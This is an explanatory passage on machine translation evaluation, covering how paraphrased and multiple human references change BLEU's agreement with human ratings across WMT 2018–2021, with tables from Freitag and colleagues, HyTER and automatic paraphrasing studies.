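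The improvement was larger for 2018, when the number of system pairs that BLEU ranked in the wrong order fell from about 15 to about 5 out of 120, among 16 systems. The linguists reworded only the half of the test set that was originally English, and the paper does not say whether the score with the standard reference came from the same half. The researchers had no second translation for 2018, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a different translator would have brought.

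### Three systems with a known difference

Competition entries differ in many ways, and their ranking does not show which difference a reference favours, so the researchers also compared three English–German systems of their own. They trained one only on parallel text, or *bitext*. Another added the automatic post-editing model from 2019, which rewrites output into more natural German. The third added back-translation. Raters preferred the more natural output of these last two systems to that of the bitext-only one.

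| | Bitext only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, WMT reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, better of two translations | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| BLEU, best of all four | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| BLEU, paraphrased WMT reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| BLEU, better of two paraphrases | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

With the WMT reference, the system that raters liked least got the highest BLEU score. The post-edited output scored 4.8 BLEU points lower than the bitext-only output, although raters scored it 1.6 points higher. On about 2,000 sentences, a BLEU difference that large is far too large to be chance. Freitag and colleagues wondered whether researchers had discarded useful methods because of such scores. They released their references so that others could recheck those decisions, and WMT offers these references alongside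 its own test data.

Here, unlike in the competition, choosing the better of two ordinary translations was not enough. It brought the back-translation system almost level with the bitext-only one but left the post-edited system 2.9 points behind. (The paper describes the correlation with human ratings as negative for every reference that includes ordinary translations. This is true of the WMT reference and the better of the two translations, but the best of all four gets two of the three pairs right.)

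Both purely paraphrased references ranked the systems in the same order as the raters. This result is less certain than the WMT reference's failure, because neighbouring systems are only 0.2 points apart and the researchers did not test whether such gaps were significant. A reference that could not distinguish the three systems would still put them in the right order about one time in six. The composite reference's agreement with the raters adds little evidence, since it reuses sentences from the paraphrased WMT reference. It is safer to conclude that paraphrasing removed a false penalty of nearly five points than that it captured the true differences between the systems.

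Oddly, human raters scored the back-translation system higher (87.8) than the two professional translations (85.3 and 86.7). WMT's own raters likewise scored Facebook's system significantly above the human reference. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, rejected that claim of superiority after a modified evaluation, though he accepted that English–German systems had matched human translators. Among other problems, he pointed to the limited translation skills of WMT's raters. If the raters in the three-system test preferred translations that are easy to check against the source, they should have favoured the bitext-only system, which was the most literal of the three. They ranked it last, so this bias cannot explain the result.

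### Word order and stock phrases

Freitag and colleagues thought the rankings improved because paraphrasing breaks up the word order of the source and stops BLEU from rewarding stock phrases.

To measure word order, they used a program that links each word in a source sentence to its counterpart in the translation, then averaged the distance between the positions of linked words. The average is small when a translation follows the source's word order closely. Paraphrasing raised it from 5.17 to 6.43 for the WMT reference and from 5.27 to 6.88 for the second translation. The linguists did change sentence structure, but some of the increase may be error, because the program has more trouble matching a word when the linguist has chosen an unusual synonym.

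The two ordinary translations follow the English word order almost equally closely, yet BLEU agreed better with the raters when it used the second one (0.76 against 0.72), so word order cannot explain that part of the improvement. It more likely comes from the accuracy of individual sentences, or from a chance resemblance between one translator's wording and one system's.

To examine stock phrases, the researchers identified the 4-grams in Facebook's output that matched the references most often. With standard references, the most frequent match was the German for ", he said." with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. A variant with a quotation mark occurred 14 times, and the German for "added that" occurred eight times. With the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "from Christine Blasey Ford" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake",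 with three matches each. A system matches these last three phrases by getting the facts of the story right, whereas almost any system that follows the structure of the English will produce "he said" in the expected place.

Freitag and colleagues say that matches on generic phrases are crucial for reaching scores above 40, but their examples are too few to establish this. Barrault and colleagues count 49,069 words in the 1,997 sentences of the German reference, which makes roughly 43,000 4-grams. The three stock phrases account for 50 of these, or about 0.1%. These phrases may be typical of thousands of rarer matches, but Freitag and colleagues do not report how many matches were generic overall.

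The paper also notes that the n-grams matching the paraphrases are mostly a subset of those matching the standard references. Paraphrasing therefore mainly removes credit for wordings that follow the source, and seldom adds credit for natural wordings that the standard reference missed. The three-system test fits this account. When the paraphrase replaced the WMT reference, the bitext-only system, which was the most literal, lost 26.9 points, the back-translation system lost 25.0 and the post-edited system lost 21.9.

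### Difference or naturalness?

Paraphrasing changed several properties of the references at once. The paraphrases were further from the source in wording and structure, and raters found them less accurate. They may also have been more natural German, but the raters scored only accuracy, so nobody measured this. The lower accuracy is very unlikely to have improved the rankings, because errors make a reference less informative. That leaves greater distance from the source and more natural German as possible explanations for the better rankings, and the two have different practical consequences.

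If paraphrased references help because they are natural, developers should ask linguists for idiomatic German, even if it stays close to the ordinary translation. But a stilted paraphrase would work just as well if the benefit comes from avoiding the phrases a literal system is likely to produce. Freitag and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing an idiomatic paraphrase with an awkward one equally far from the original. Their pilot shows only that mild rewording barely changes the scores. Their analysis of matched n-grams supports the second explanation, because a reference can lower the score of literal output without being natural itself.

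How Facebook built its system fits the naturalness explanation, but only loosely. Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019), in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, describe how the system produced up to 50 translations *y* of each source sentence *x* and chose the one with the highest value of

log P(y|x) + λ<sub>1</sub> log P(x|y) + λ<sub>2</sub> log P(y)

The first two terms measure how well the translation and the source predict each other. The last comes from a language model trained on German news, so it favours sentences that resemble ordinary German. The team set the weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, along with a length penalty, to maximise BLEU on the 2014 and 2016 test sets, in which half of the references were originally German. These choices should make the output more natural. But back-translation was close to standard among the 2019 entries, and nobody measured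 how natural each system's German was, so the ranking of the top seven cannot show that the paraphrased references gave more natural output higher scores.

The evidence also covers only one language pair in one direction, and German word order is freer than English word order, which may make such paraphrases easier to produce. The results for the six metrics are not independent, because every metric scored the same output and was tested against the same human ratings. The paper gives no confidence intervals for tau, and several of the differences it discusses amount to one or two pairs of systems being ranked differently.

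The reversal between Facebook and MSRA is enough on its own to establish that references can change which system wins. The post-editing result is equally solid evidence that ordinary references can heavily penalise an improvement. The claim that paraphrased references rank good systems correctly is promising but unproven, because it rests on gaps of 0.2 points and on human scores that change with the method of averaging.

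Freitag and colleagues recommended using a single paraphrased reference, since building a composite of two costs more than twice as much for little benefit. But Libovický (2020), in *Machine Translation Weekly 38*, judged from the same correlations that having a third person choose the better of two translations was about as good as having one translation paraphrased and checked. He doubted that a large public campaign such as WMT could afford either. The two methods do differ little on the competition data. The case for paraphrasing rests mainly on the post-edited system, which was still 2.9 points behind a system that raters liked less when both were scored against the better of the two translations.

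## Later tests of paraphrased references and of the human ratings behind them

Researchers first used paraphrased references to compare finished systems. Using them to choose each change while building a system is a harder test, because making many choices by one score tends to produce output that scores well only because of the score's flaws. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) checked whether paraphrased references would lead developers to poor translations with high scores.

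### Building a system with paraphrased references

The researchers rebuilt Facebook's winning system from the 2019 English–German competition twice. For one version, they made every choice by BLEU on the standard references of the 2018 test set. For the other, they computed BLEU on new paraphrases of the references in the English-original half of that set. They then translated the 2019 test set with both versions and had professional linguists rate 1,000 sentences. Ten linguists saw the source and scored quality from 0 to 6. Another ten did not see the source and chose the more fluent translation.

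| | Tuned on standard references | Tuned on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, WMT reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, second standard translation | 36.7 | 34.4 |
| BLEU, paraphrased WMT reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| BLEU, natural German reference (German-original sentences) | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| Quality rating | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The version tuned on paraphrases scored 5.2 points lower on standard BLEU, a drop that would normally lead a developer to discard it, yet the linguists preferred its fluency by more than two to one. That preference is much stronger evidence than the small differences in human ratings in the earlier three-system test. This version also scored 2.8 BLEU points higher on sentences where German journalists had written the references themselves, so tuning on paraphrases brought the output closer to natural German.

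The two versions translated idioms differently. For "You have to tip your cap", the version tuned on standard references produced a German sentence about tipping the cap over, while the version tuned on paraphrases used the German idiom for raising one's hat. For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the first translation kept the animal, and the second meant that everything would be different tomorrow. The freer wording was sometimes wrong, as when the version tuned on paraphrases translated "run", in a sentence saying that 32 percent "supported such a run", with a German word for a rush or onslaught.

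Two steps in building the system moved standard and paraphrase BLEU in opposite directions. Adding back-translation lowered standard BLEU on the 2019 sentences originally written in English from 42.3 to 39.4 but raised paraphrase BLEU from 12.6 to 13.1. The standard version kept back-translation because it raised BLEU on the 2018 test set as a whole, half of which was originally German. Combining the predictions of four models in an ensemble raised standard BLEU from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered paraphrase BLEU from 13.6 to 13.3. Freitag and colleagues suspect that an ensemble favours average wording because it promotes phrases common to all four models' predictions. They left the ensemble out of the version tuned on paraphrases.

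The linguists rated only the two finished versions, so it is unknown whether leaving out the ensemble helped. On the 2018 data, which guided the decision, the ensemble lowered paraphrase BLEU by only 0.1 points. The last step, choosing among candidate translations, probably mattered more. Like Facebook's original, both systems chose each translation from 50 candidates by a weighted score, but the score now combined 23 models. Two of these were language models, one trained on original German news and the other on German machine-translated from English, so the weights could directly favour natural German. When the researchers tuned the weights using paraphrased references, paraphrase BLEU on the 2018 data rose from 13.8 to 14.7.

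The comparison is imperfect because only the standard version's tuning data included the German-original half. But those natural references should have improved the standard version's German, so the mismatch probably made the benefit of paraphrases look smaller. A bigger limitation is that the experiment covers only one language pair and one kind of system.

### The WMT20 metrics task

In 2020, WMT gave metric developers a paraphrased reference for English–German, the only language pair that had one. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, compared it with two standard translations, Human-A (the main reference) and Human-B. They first measured how well each metric's scores correlated with WMT's human ratings of 11 machine systems. They then added one of the human translations to the systems being scored, to see whether the metrics' scores would reflect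 its quality.

The table gives Pearson correlations for five metrics. COMET is a neural metric trained on human ratings.

| Metric | Machines only: Human-A as reference | Machines only: Human-B | Machines only: paraphrase | Human-B added: Human-A as reference | Human-B added: paraphrase | Human-A added: Human-B as reference | Human-A added: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.830 | 0.458 | 0.868 | 0.672 | 0.665 |
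| chrF | 0.862 | 0.874 | 0.883 | 0.599 | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.645 |
| CharacTER | 0.868 | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.472 | 0.890 | 0.736 | 0.638 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.640 | 0.895 | 0.830 | 0.697 |
| COMET | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.879 | 0.822 |

Paraphrasing made little difference when only machine systems were scored. Of the 24 metrics that used a reference, nine had a higher correlation using the paraphrase than using Human-A and 15 had a lower one, mostly by a few hundredths or less. BLEU did slightly better with the paraphrase than with Human-A and slightly worse than with Human-B. The improvements that paraphrases had brought on the 2018 and 2019 data did not recur.

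The results with human translations look contradictory. When Human-B joined the list, the paraphrase gave all 24 metrics a higher correlation than Human-A did, and BLEU's nearly doubled. When Human-A joined instead, the paraphrase gave 20 of the 24 a lower correlation than Human-B did. (Mathur and colleagues write that the paraphrase raised correlations in both cases, but their own figures show this only for Human-B.)

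With a standard reference, metrics based on matching words or characters typically ranked about ten machine systems above a human translation. With the paraphrased reference, nearly every metric ranked both human translations above all the machines. WMT's raters had put Human-B first, so its rise brought the metrics closer to the ratings. But they had put Human-A fourth, behind two machine systems, so ranking it above all the machines lowered the metrics' correlation with the ratings. Most metrics also scored Human-A above Human-B. The linguists seem to have made the paraphrase from Human-A, and leftover wording may have given it an unfair advantage, so Human-B's rise is better evidence that paraphrased references help metrics give good human translations the high scores they deserve.

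*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) lists this task among the conflicting evidence on how reference quality affects automatic evaluation. The conflict over paraphrases is narrower than that suggests. In 2020, paraphrased references did not help metrics rank machine translation systems, but they did help them place human translations. How much they seemed to help depended on whether WMT's raters had judged Human-A correctly.

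Mathur and colleagues, who had reason to doubt WMT's raters, hired ten professional linguists to rescore Human-A and the two machine systems those raters had placed above it, from Tohoku and OPPO. WMT's raters had given Human-A 85.1 points, Tohoku 88.6 and OPPO 87.4. The professionals gave them 84.1, 74.7 and 73.7. The professionals' ranking matched the ranking by average metric score with the paraphrased reference, but with only three translations this is weak support for the paraphrase.

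### Professional translators re-rate the systems

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated ten of the 2020 English–German translations, including all three human ones. Professional translators marked errors under MQM. Three translators rated each segment, whereas WMT had collected fewer than one usable rating per two segments. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the method, the researchers also had crowd workers and other professionals score the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

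| Translation | WMT rank | Crowd workers, 0–6: rank | Professionals, 0–6: rank | MQM rank | MQM penalty per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
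| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

The paraphrase rose from last to third, above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less skilled raters prefer literal translations, and that raters using MQM are less likely to mark free translations down because they must point to an actual error. The professionals who used the simple scale also ranked the paraphrase third, so their skill seems to have mattered more than the error marking.

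The MQM ratings also offer some evidence about why paraphrased references might work. The paraphrase was less accurate than the standard translations, as the raters in the first experiment had found. It also lost more points for fluency, 0.50 per segment against 0.33 for Human-A and 0.28 for Human-B. The fluency category covers grammar, spelling, punctuation and register but not awkward style, so it is an incomplete measure of natural German. Still, these scores don't suggest that the linguists wrote better German when they paraphrased. If paraphrased references rank systems better, it is more likely because they avoid the wording that literal systems produce.

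The new ratings also changed the order of the machine systems. WMT's ratings, which researchers had used to judge automatic metrics, agree with the professionals' MQM ratings on 14 of the 21 pairs of machine systems, for a tau of 0.33. The metrics, using a standard reference, agreed more closely with MQM, with an average tau of 0.64, or about 17 pairs.

This weakens every correlation in the earlier tests. The same metric scores had an average tau of only 0.44 with WMT's ratings, so replacing the ratings raised tau by 0.20. By comparison, paraphrasing the 2019 reference raised BLEU's tau by 0.07 in the original experiment. The 2020 figures cover only seven machine systems, so reversing one pair of systems changes tau by almost 0.1. If the older raters favoured literal wording, they would have marked down natural output and hidden some of the benefit of paraphrased references. But other rating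 mistakes could have moved the correlations either way. The older correlations can't show whether a difference of a few system pairs between two references is real.

### Did the raters see the reference?

Raters who compare a translation with a reference may favour wording that resembles the reference, as BLEU does. Researchers call this *reference bias*. If the raters used the standard reference, this bias would make a paraphrased reference look worse than it is. Fomicheva and Specia (2016) found reference bias in raters, but Ma and colleagues (2017) disputed the finding, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

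WMT's Chinese–English ratings of 2020 show how hard it is to isolate reference bias. Crowd workers compared each translation with a reference. Among the nine translations rated in both WMT and the MQM study, they ranked the only human one last. The MQM raters, who worked from the source, ranked it above all eight machine translations. Reference bias could explain this difference, but crowd workers who saw the source and no reference still ranked the human translation seventh of ten. Professionals using the same scale ranked it second. Much of the error therefore came from the crowd workers' lack of skill.

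The ratings that matter for the original paraphrase experiment are those for English–German in 2018 and 2019. WMT collected both source-based and reference-based ratings in 2019, but the English–German raters almost certainly compared translations with the source, because they also scored the human reference, which would have been pointless if it had been their basis for comparison. If so, they could not have favoured systems for resembling the reference, since they were not shown it as a standard.

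*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of both kinds of rating as an update for 2019, which suggests that the 2018 raters mostly worked from the reference. Any bias would then have favoured the standard reference, because the raters and BLEU would have used the same text. Yet BLEU agreed with the raters much better when it used the paraphrase. So reference bias cannot explain the improvement in either year, and in 2018 it may have made the improvement look smaller. The raters' limited skill is a more serious problem for both years.

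### Four references in 2021

The organisers of the 2021 metrics task collected MQM ratings instead of relying on WMT's usual ratings, and they also rated the references (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021, *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*). English–German started with two references, A and B. A had more errors than the output of two machine systems, and B was so similar to one system's output that the organisers thought its translator had probably edited that output. Microsoft and Google paid for two more references, C and D, which turned out to be the best translations in the test.

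The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy. The 13 machine systems form 78 pairs.

| | Reference A | Reference C | Reference D |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM penalty of the reference | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| BLEU | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| chrF | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average of 13 metrics | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

References C and D were about equally good, but BLEU ordered about 16 more pairs correctly with C than with D. It also did better with A than with D, although A had more than twice as many error points. Switching from D to C raised BLEU's accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for paraphrasing the 2019 reference. The choice between two good translators can therefore matter more than whether someone paraphrases their work.

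The organisers could not explain the difference. A possible cause is that one translator's phrasing resembled certain systems' output, since BLEU and BERTScore changed a great deal between C and D while YiSi-1 did not change at all. BERTScore and YiSi-1 are both neural metrics, so the type of metric does not explain the pattern.

Serious errors in a reference have a clearer effect. For a set of TED talks translated from Chinese into English, the first reference had an average penalty of 5.52 points per segment, worse than every machine system. With that reference, BLEU ordered only 30% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. With a new reference that had a penalty of 0.42, BLEU ordered 65% correctly. Among the better English–German references, however, accuracy did not predict which would work best.

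The MQM ratings behind these figures are open to question. When an annotator from the translation company Unbabel re-rated 5,056 segments of English–German talks that Google's annotators had already rated, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.21. The order of the systems stayed fairly similar, which matters more here, but some of the gap between C and D may still be noise.

### Why paraphrased references did not catch on

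WMT does not seem to have made paraphrased references a regular part of its tests. The report on the 2021 metrics task describes its references as human translations made from scratch, and does not identify any of the four English–German ones as a paraphrase. Kanojia and colleagues report that by 2026, ten language pairs in WMT's main translation task had no human reference, because these are expensive and hard to produce for many languages.

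Cost probably discouraged the use of paraphrases even more, since someone must translate the text before a second linguist can reword it. Programs could reword translations cheaply, but in 2020 their paraphrases became much less accurate as they moved further from the original wording, and the more distant paraphrases were the ones that were supposed to help. *ParBLEU (2020)* gave metrics automatic paraphrases as extra references and found some gains, but not systematic ones.

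WMT could also expect little benefit from paraphrased references, because it mainly needed metrics to rank machine systems, and its 2020 test found that paraphrases hardly changed how well metrics did this. Paraphrases gave their best results in tuning a single system and in comparing machines with human translators. A company developing an English–German system could still have good reason to pay for a few thousand paraphrased sentences, because it would use them for many decisions.

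## Why adding references can help or fail to help

In the 2021 competition, BLEU's accuracy in ranking English–German systems changed by 21 percentage points depending on which of two good translators had written the reference. Adding the second translation as a reference doesn't always improve the rankings, although BLEU's inventors designed it to work with several references. The addition is meant to keep a system from being penalized for agreeing with only one of the translators. In a 2020 experiment by Freitag and colleagues, BLEU ranked systems no better with two ordinary translations than with the better of the two alone.

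### How BLEU combines references

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues explained in *BLEU* that, with several references, the metric clips the candidate's count of each n-gram at the highest count in any one reference. In one of their examples, the candidate is "the" repeated seven times. "The" appears twice in the reference "the cat is on the mat" and once in "there is a cat on the mat", so BLEU gives credit for two, and the 1-gram precision is 2/7. Adding the counts from both references would have given 3/7.

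BLEU's brevity penalty is based on the reference closest in length to the candidate. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, a 12-word candidate receives no penalty. BLEU doesn't penalise omissions through recall, the share of the references' words that the candidate reproduces, because with several references recall rewards a candidate for combining their alternative wordings. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate with the highest recall is "I always invariably perpetually do".

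Extra references usually raise the score. On about 500 sentences, the same human translator scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four, so scores based on different numbers of references are not comparable.

Researchers can also score the candidate against each reference separately and take the average or the maximum. Most neural metrics require this because they accept only one reference at a time. The church-bells example shows how the methods differ. Reference A was "the bells fell silent because the churches face problems", and reference B was "the churches face problems so the bells no longer ring". The table adds a third candidate, which gets the story backwards.

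| Candidate | A alone | B alone | Average | Maximum | BLEU with A and B combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "the bells fell silent because the churches have problems" | 75 | 0 | 38 | 75 | 75 |
| 2: "the churches face trouble so the bells no longer ring" | 0 | 66 | 33 | 66 | 66 |
| 3: "the bells no longer fell silent because the churches face problems" | 63 | 47 | 55 | 63 | 81 |

When scored against both references together, candidates 1 and 2 keep the scores they had against the nearer reference, so each valid wording gets credit. Averaging each candidate's scores against the two references halves its score, because it penalises the candidate for not resembling the other reference.

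Candidate 3 takes "the bells no longer" from reference B and the rest from reference A. All of its words and most of its longer n-grams occur in one reference or the other, so it gets the highest combined BLEU score. It also ranks first by average score, because it partly resembles both references, but last by maximum score. Smoothing changes the scores but not candidate 3's rank in any of the last three columns. An extra reference therefore gives credit to more good translations, but also to more bad ones.

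### The number of valid translations

Two or four references are a tiny sample of the possible translations. To find out how tiny, Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, had annotators write as many English translations as they could of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Annotators can't type out millions of sentences, so they built them from phrases. For the Spanish phrase "primer ministro", for example, an annotator would enter "prime minister", "PM", "head of government" and "premier", and could then reuse this set in larger phrases, such as "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy". Each such choice multiplies the number of sentences.

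One annotator needed two to two and a half hours per sentence. When Dreyer and Marcu combined all the annotators' work, the median sentence had more than 20 billion translations in either language. Most differ only slightly, and some are ungrammatical.

Even these sets did not contain every translation that a professional had produced independently. Turning such a translation into the nearest one in the set required edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", "this" for "that", or a different spelling. The rest were differences the annotators had not thought of.

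*Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (Bojar, Macháček et al., 2013) describes a similar tool, used to translate 50 sentences into Czech, which has freer word order and more word endings than English. In "the city council approved a new regulation", the Czech verb determines the grammatical case of "new regulation", so the tool let annotators set conditions on what a phrase could combine with. Annotators spent up to two hours on a sentence and produced tens or hundreds of thousands of translations. When two annotators worked on the same sentence, on average only 4.4% of their combined translations appeared in both sets.

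### More references or more sentences

Soon after BLEU appeared, *How Does Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation Correlate With Human Scoring* (Finch, Akiba and Sumita, 2004) examined whether more references would bring BLEU and three other metrics closer to human judgment. Dreyer and Marcu's later results suggest that this depends on how much text the metric scores at once.

"HyTER: Meaning-Equivalent Semantics for Translation Evaluation" measured how well automatic metrics' scores correlated with the number of edits a person needed to correct each translation. It used translations from five systems, in random sets of 1 to 64 sentences. The paper's own metric, HyTER, counts the edits between a candidate and the nearest of billions of reference translations.

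| Sentences per set | Arabic: BLEU, 1 reference | Arabic: BLEU, 4 references | Arabic: HyTER | Chinese: BLEU, 1 reference | Chinese: BLEU, 4 references | Chinese: HyTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

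On single sentences, three more references improved BLEU a great deal. On 64 sentences they made almost no difference, and neither did billions. This is what one would expect if a single reference mainly adds noise, which evens out over many sentences. More sentences then do the same job as more references. (The sets of 64 came from only 82 sentences and five systems of varied design, so the correlations near 1 say little about closely matched systems.)

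"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" had found the same thing in a small test, which used 40 news stories with four references each. Scoring with one randomly chosen reference per story left the five systems in the same order as scoring with all four. The paper concluded that one reference is enough for a large test set, "provided that the translations are not all from the same translator".

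Bojar and colleagues' data let us directly compare adding references with adding sentences. The table gives the Pearson correlation between BLEU and the human ranking of the English–Czech systems in the 2011 WMT competition.

| References per sentence | 50 sentences | 3,003 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Up to 50,000 | 0.78 | – |

A test set of 3,003 sentences with one reference each did slightly better than 50 sentences with four references each. The huge reference sets did best, but the improvement levelled off at around 5,000 references per sentence. Producing these sets took about 200 hours, roughly the time needed to translate 3,003 sentences once. Bojar and colleagues would not say which was the better use of the time, because their annotators had been able to consult existing translations.

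A handful of references from the large sets was already enough to bring the 50 sentences to about 0.69. But those references were drawn at random from thousands of options, and the first five translations a person thinks of would probably be more alike.

Other tasks show similar gains. For dialogue, *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) found that the benefit levelled off at about eight references. In summarisation, *References Matter* (2025) found that agreement with human ratings of single summaries rose steadily with the number of human-written references on SummEval, whose summaries come from systems older than today's language models. The number of references also affected which metric looked best. With only one reference, the neural metric BLEURT typically did worse than ROUGE, which counts matching n-grams.

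More references also make it easier to tell human translations from machine ones. Dreyer and Marcu measured how far each translation fell short of a perfect score. Under BLEU with one reference, machine translations from Arabic fell short by 1.15 times as much as human ones. The ratio was 1.38 with three references, and 1.90 under HyTER, which uses billions of references. A good human translation often differs from a single reference almost as much as a mediocre machine translation does, and testing on more sentences doesn't change that.

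### Why a second reference did not help in 2020

Freitag and colleagues had 1,997 sentences, enough for most of this noise to average out. BLEU's tau was 0.72 with one ordinary translation, 0.76 with the other, and 0.75 with both. It was 0.79 with the two paraphrased references, the same as with the paraphrased WMT reference alone, and 0.75 with all four texts.

The researchers blame habits that the translators shared. Both had followed the English word order closely, so a system that did the same could match either of them, while a system that restructured the sentence matched neither. BLEU's inventors had relied on translators having different styles. They gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia", and expected such effects to cancel out because the references came from several people. But they can cancel out only preferences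 that those people don't share.

Paraphrases do differ in that way, but adding them to the ordinary translations had no effect because of how BLEU counts matches. It uses the highest count in any reference, so a new reference can add matches but never remove one. With the ordinary translations back in the set, literal systems regained the credit they had lost when scored against the paraphrases alone, and the paraphrases added few new matches.

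Choosing one reference for each sentence avoids this problem because matching the rejected reference no longer raises the score. That may be why using the better-rated of the two ordinary translations of each sentence gave a tau of 0.78, although the raters' choice also removed the less accurate translations.

These differences are small. Adding the other translation to the WMT reference would have put about three more pairs of systems out of 231 in the correct order. Combining references seems a reasonable way to guard against a bad one, since the combined result was close to that of the better reference, but it does not remove a bias that all the references share.

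In the Czech results, by contrast, four references did better than one even on 3,003 sentences. The three extra references were translated from a German version of the test set. Translators working from German have no English word order to copy, so they may have supplied the variety that was missing in 2020. Nobody tested this, and the systems were also of an older type.

### Automatic paraphrases

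Because human references are expensive, researchers have long tried to generate more of them automatically. Kauchak and Barzilay's *Paraphrasing for Automatic Evaluation* (2006) was one of several early attempts to allow for synonyms using a resource such as WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Replacing words with synonyms doesn't change the structure of a sentence. By 2020, neural networks could rewrite whole sentences fluently, and *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether using these rewrites as extra references would make BLEU a better metric.

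"A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing" used models trained to "translate" English into English on about 20 million sentences paired with paraphrases. The models produced up to 20 paraphrases of each reference in the 2019 WMT test sets for translation into English. The simplest method took the paraphrases that the model considered most probable. Another picked words partly at random, which gave more variety but more mistakes. Two others sorted sentences into 256 groups, one by meaning and the other by grammatical structure, and had the model write paraphrases belonging to different groups. When the groups were assigned at random as a control, the model wrote nearly the same sentence every time.

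The table shows the results for five added paraphrases. Diversity runs from 0, when all paraphrases of a sentence use the same words, to 1, when they share no words. The accuracy ratings, out of 100, come from a sample of German–English references.

| Method | Diversity of words | Accuracy rating | Average gain in BLEU's correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.10 | – | 0.017 |
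| Most probable paraphrases | 0.22 | 91.7 | 0.020 |
| Groups by meaning | 0.24 | 90.1 | 0.020 |
| Groups by structure | 0.28 | 88.0 | 0.020 |
| Partly random words | 0.41 | 85.0 | 0.024 |

The most varied paraphrases helped most, even though they were the least accurate. But five nearly identical paraphrases gave most of that benefit, so variety accounts for little of an already small gain. Using 10 or 20 paraphrases helped no more than using 5. For Finnish and Gujarati, the paraphrases did not help. The best metric in each language pair was on average 0.079 ahead of ordinary BLEU, more than three times the gain from the best of these methods.

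The researchers also tried to make the paraphrases resemble the output of good systems, though they did not filter out inaccurate paraphrases. They looked for n-grams missing from the reference but present in at least 75% of the better systems' outputs, and for each one they made the model write a paraphrase containing it. To avoid rewarding the systems that supplied the n-grams, they split the systems into two groups, took the n-grams from one and scored only the other. The average gain was 0.025, about the same as with partly random words, although the n-gram paraphrases were much less varied.

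Two native speakers also shared the work of writing five paraphrases for each of 500 references, making them as different as possible. These were almost twice as varied as the best automatic ones, and more accurate. They improved BLEU's ranking of systems more than any automatic method did, but only modestly. In comparisons of single sentences, they corrected 8.3% of BLEU's decisions but turned another 6.5% from right to wrong. Bawden and colleagues conclude that even good paraphrases match bad translations as well as good ones, as both references did for candidate 3 in the bells example. If so, this is a limit of BLEU itself that better paraphrases will not remove.

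### References written by language models

Large language models can rewrite a sentence more freely and with fewer mistakes than the models of 2020. Two teams used GPT-3.5 to produce extra references for the 2022 WMT data, which cover Chinese–English, English–German and English–Russian and include MQM ratings.

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had the model rewrite each reference in ten ways, such as by changing the order, structure, voice, tense or level of formality, or by using synonyms. They kept the original alongside the ten new versions and used each candidate's highest score against any of them.

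In *Towards Multiple References Era*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave a model the source sentence and the human reference and had it write 40 new references. They left out the human reference when they ranked systems with n-gram metrics, because including it made the results worse.

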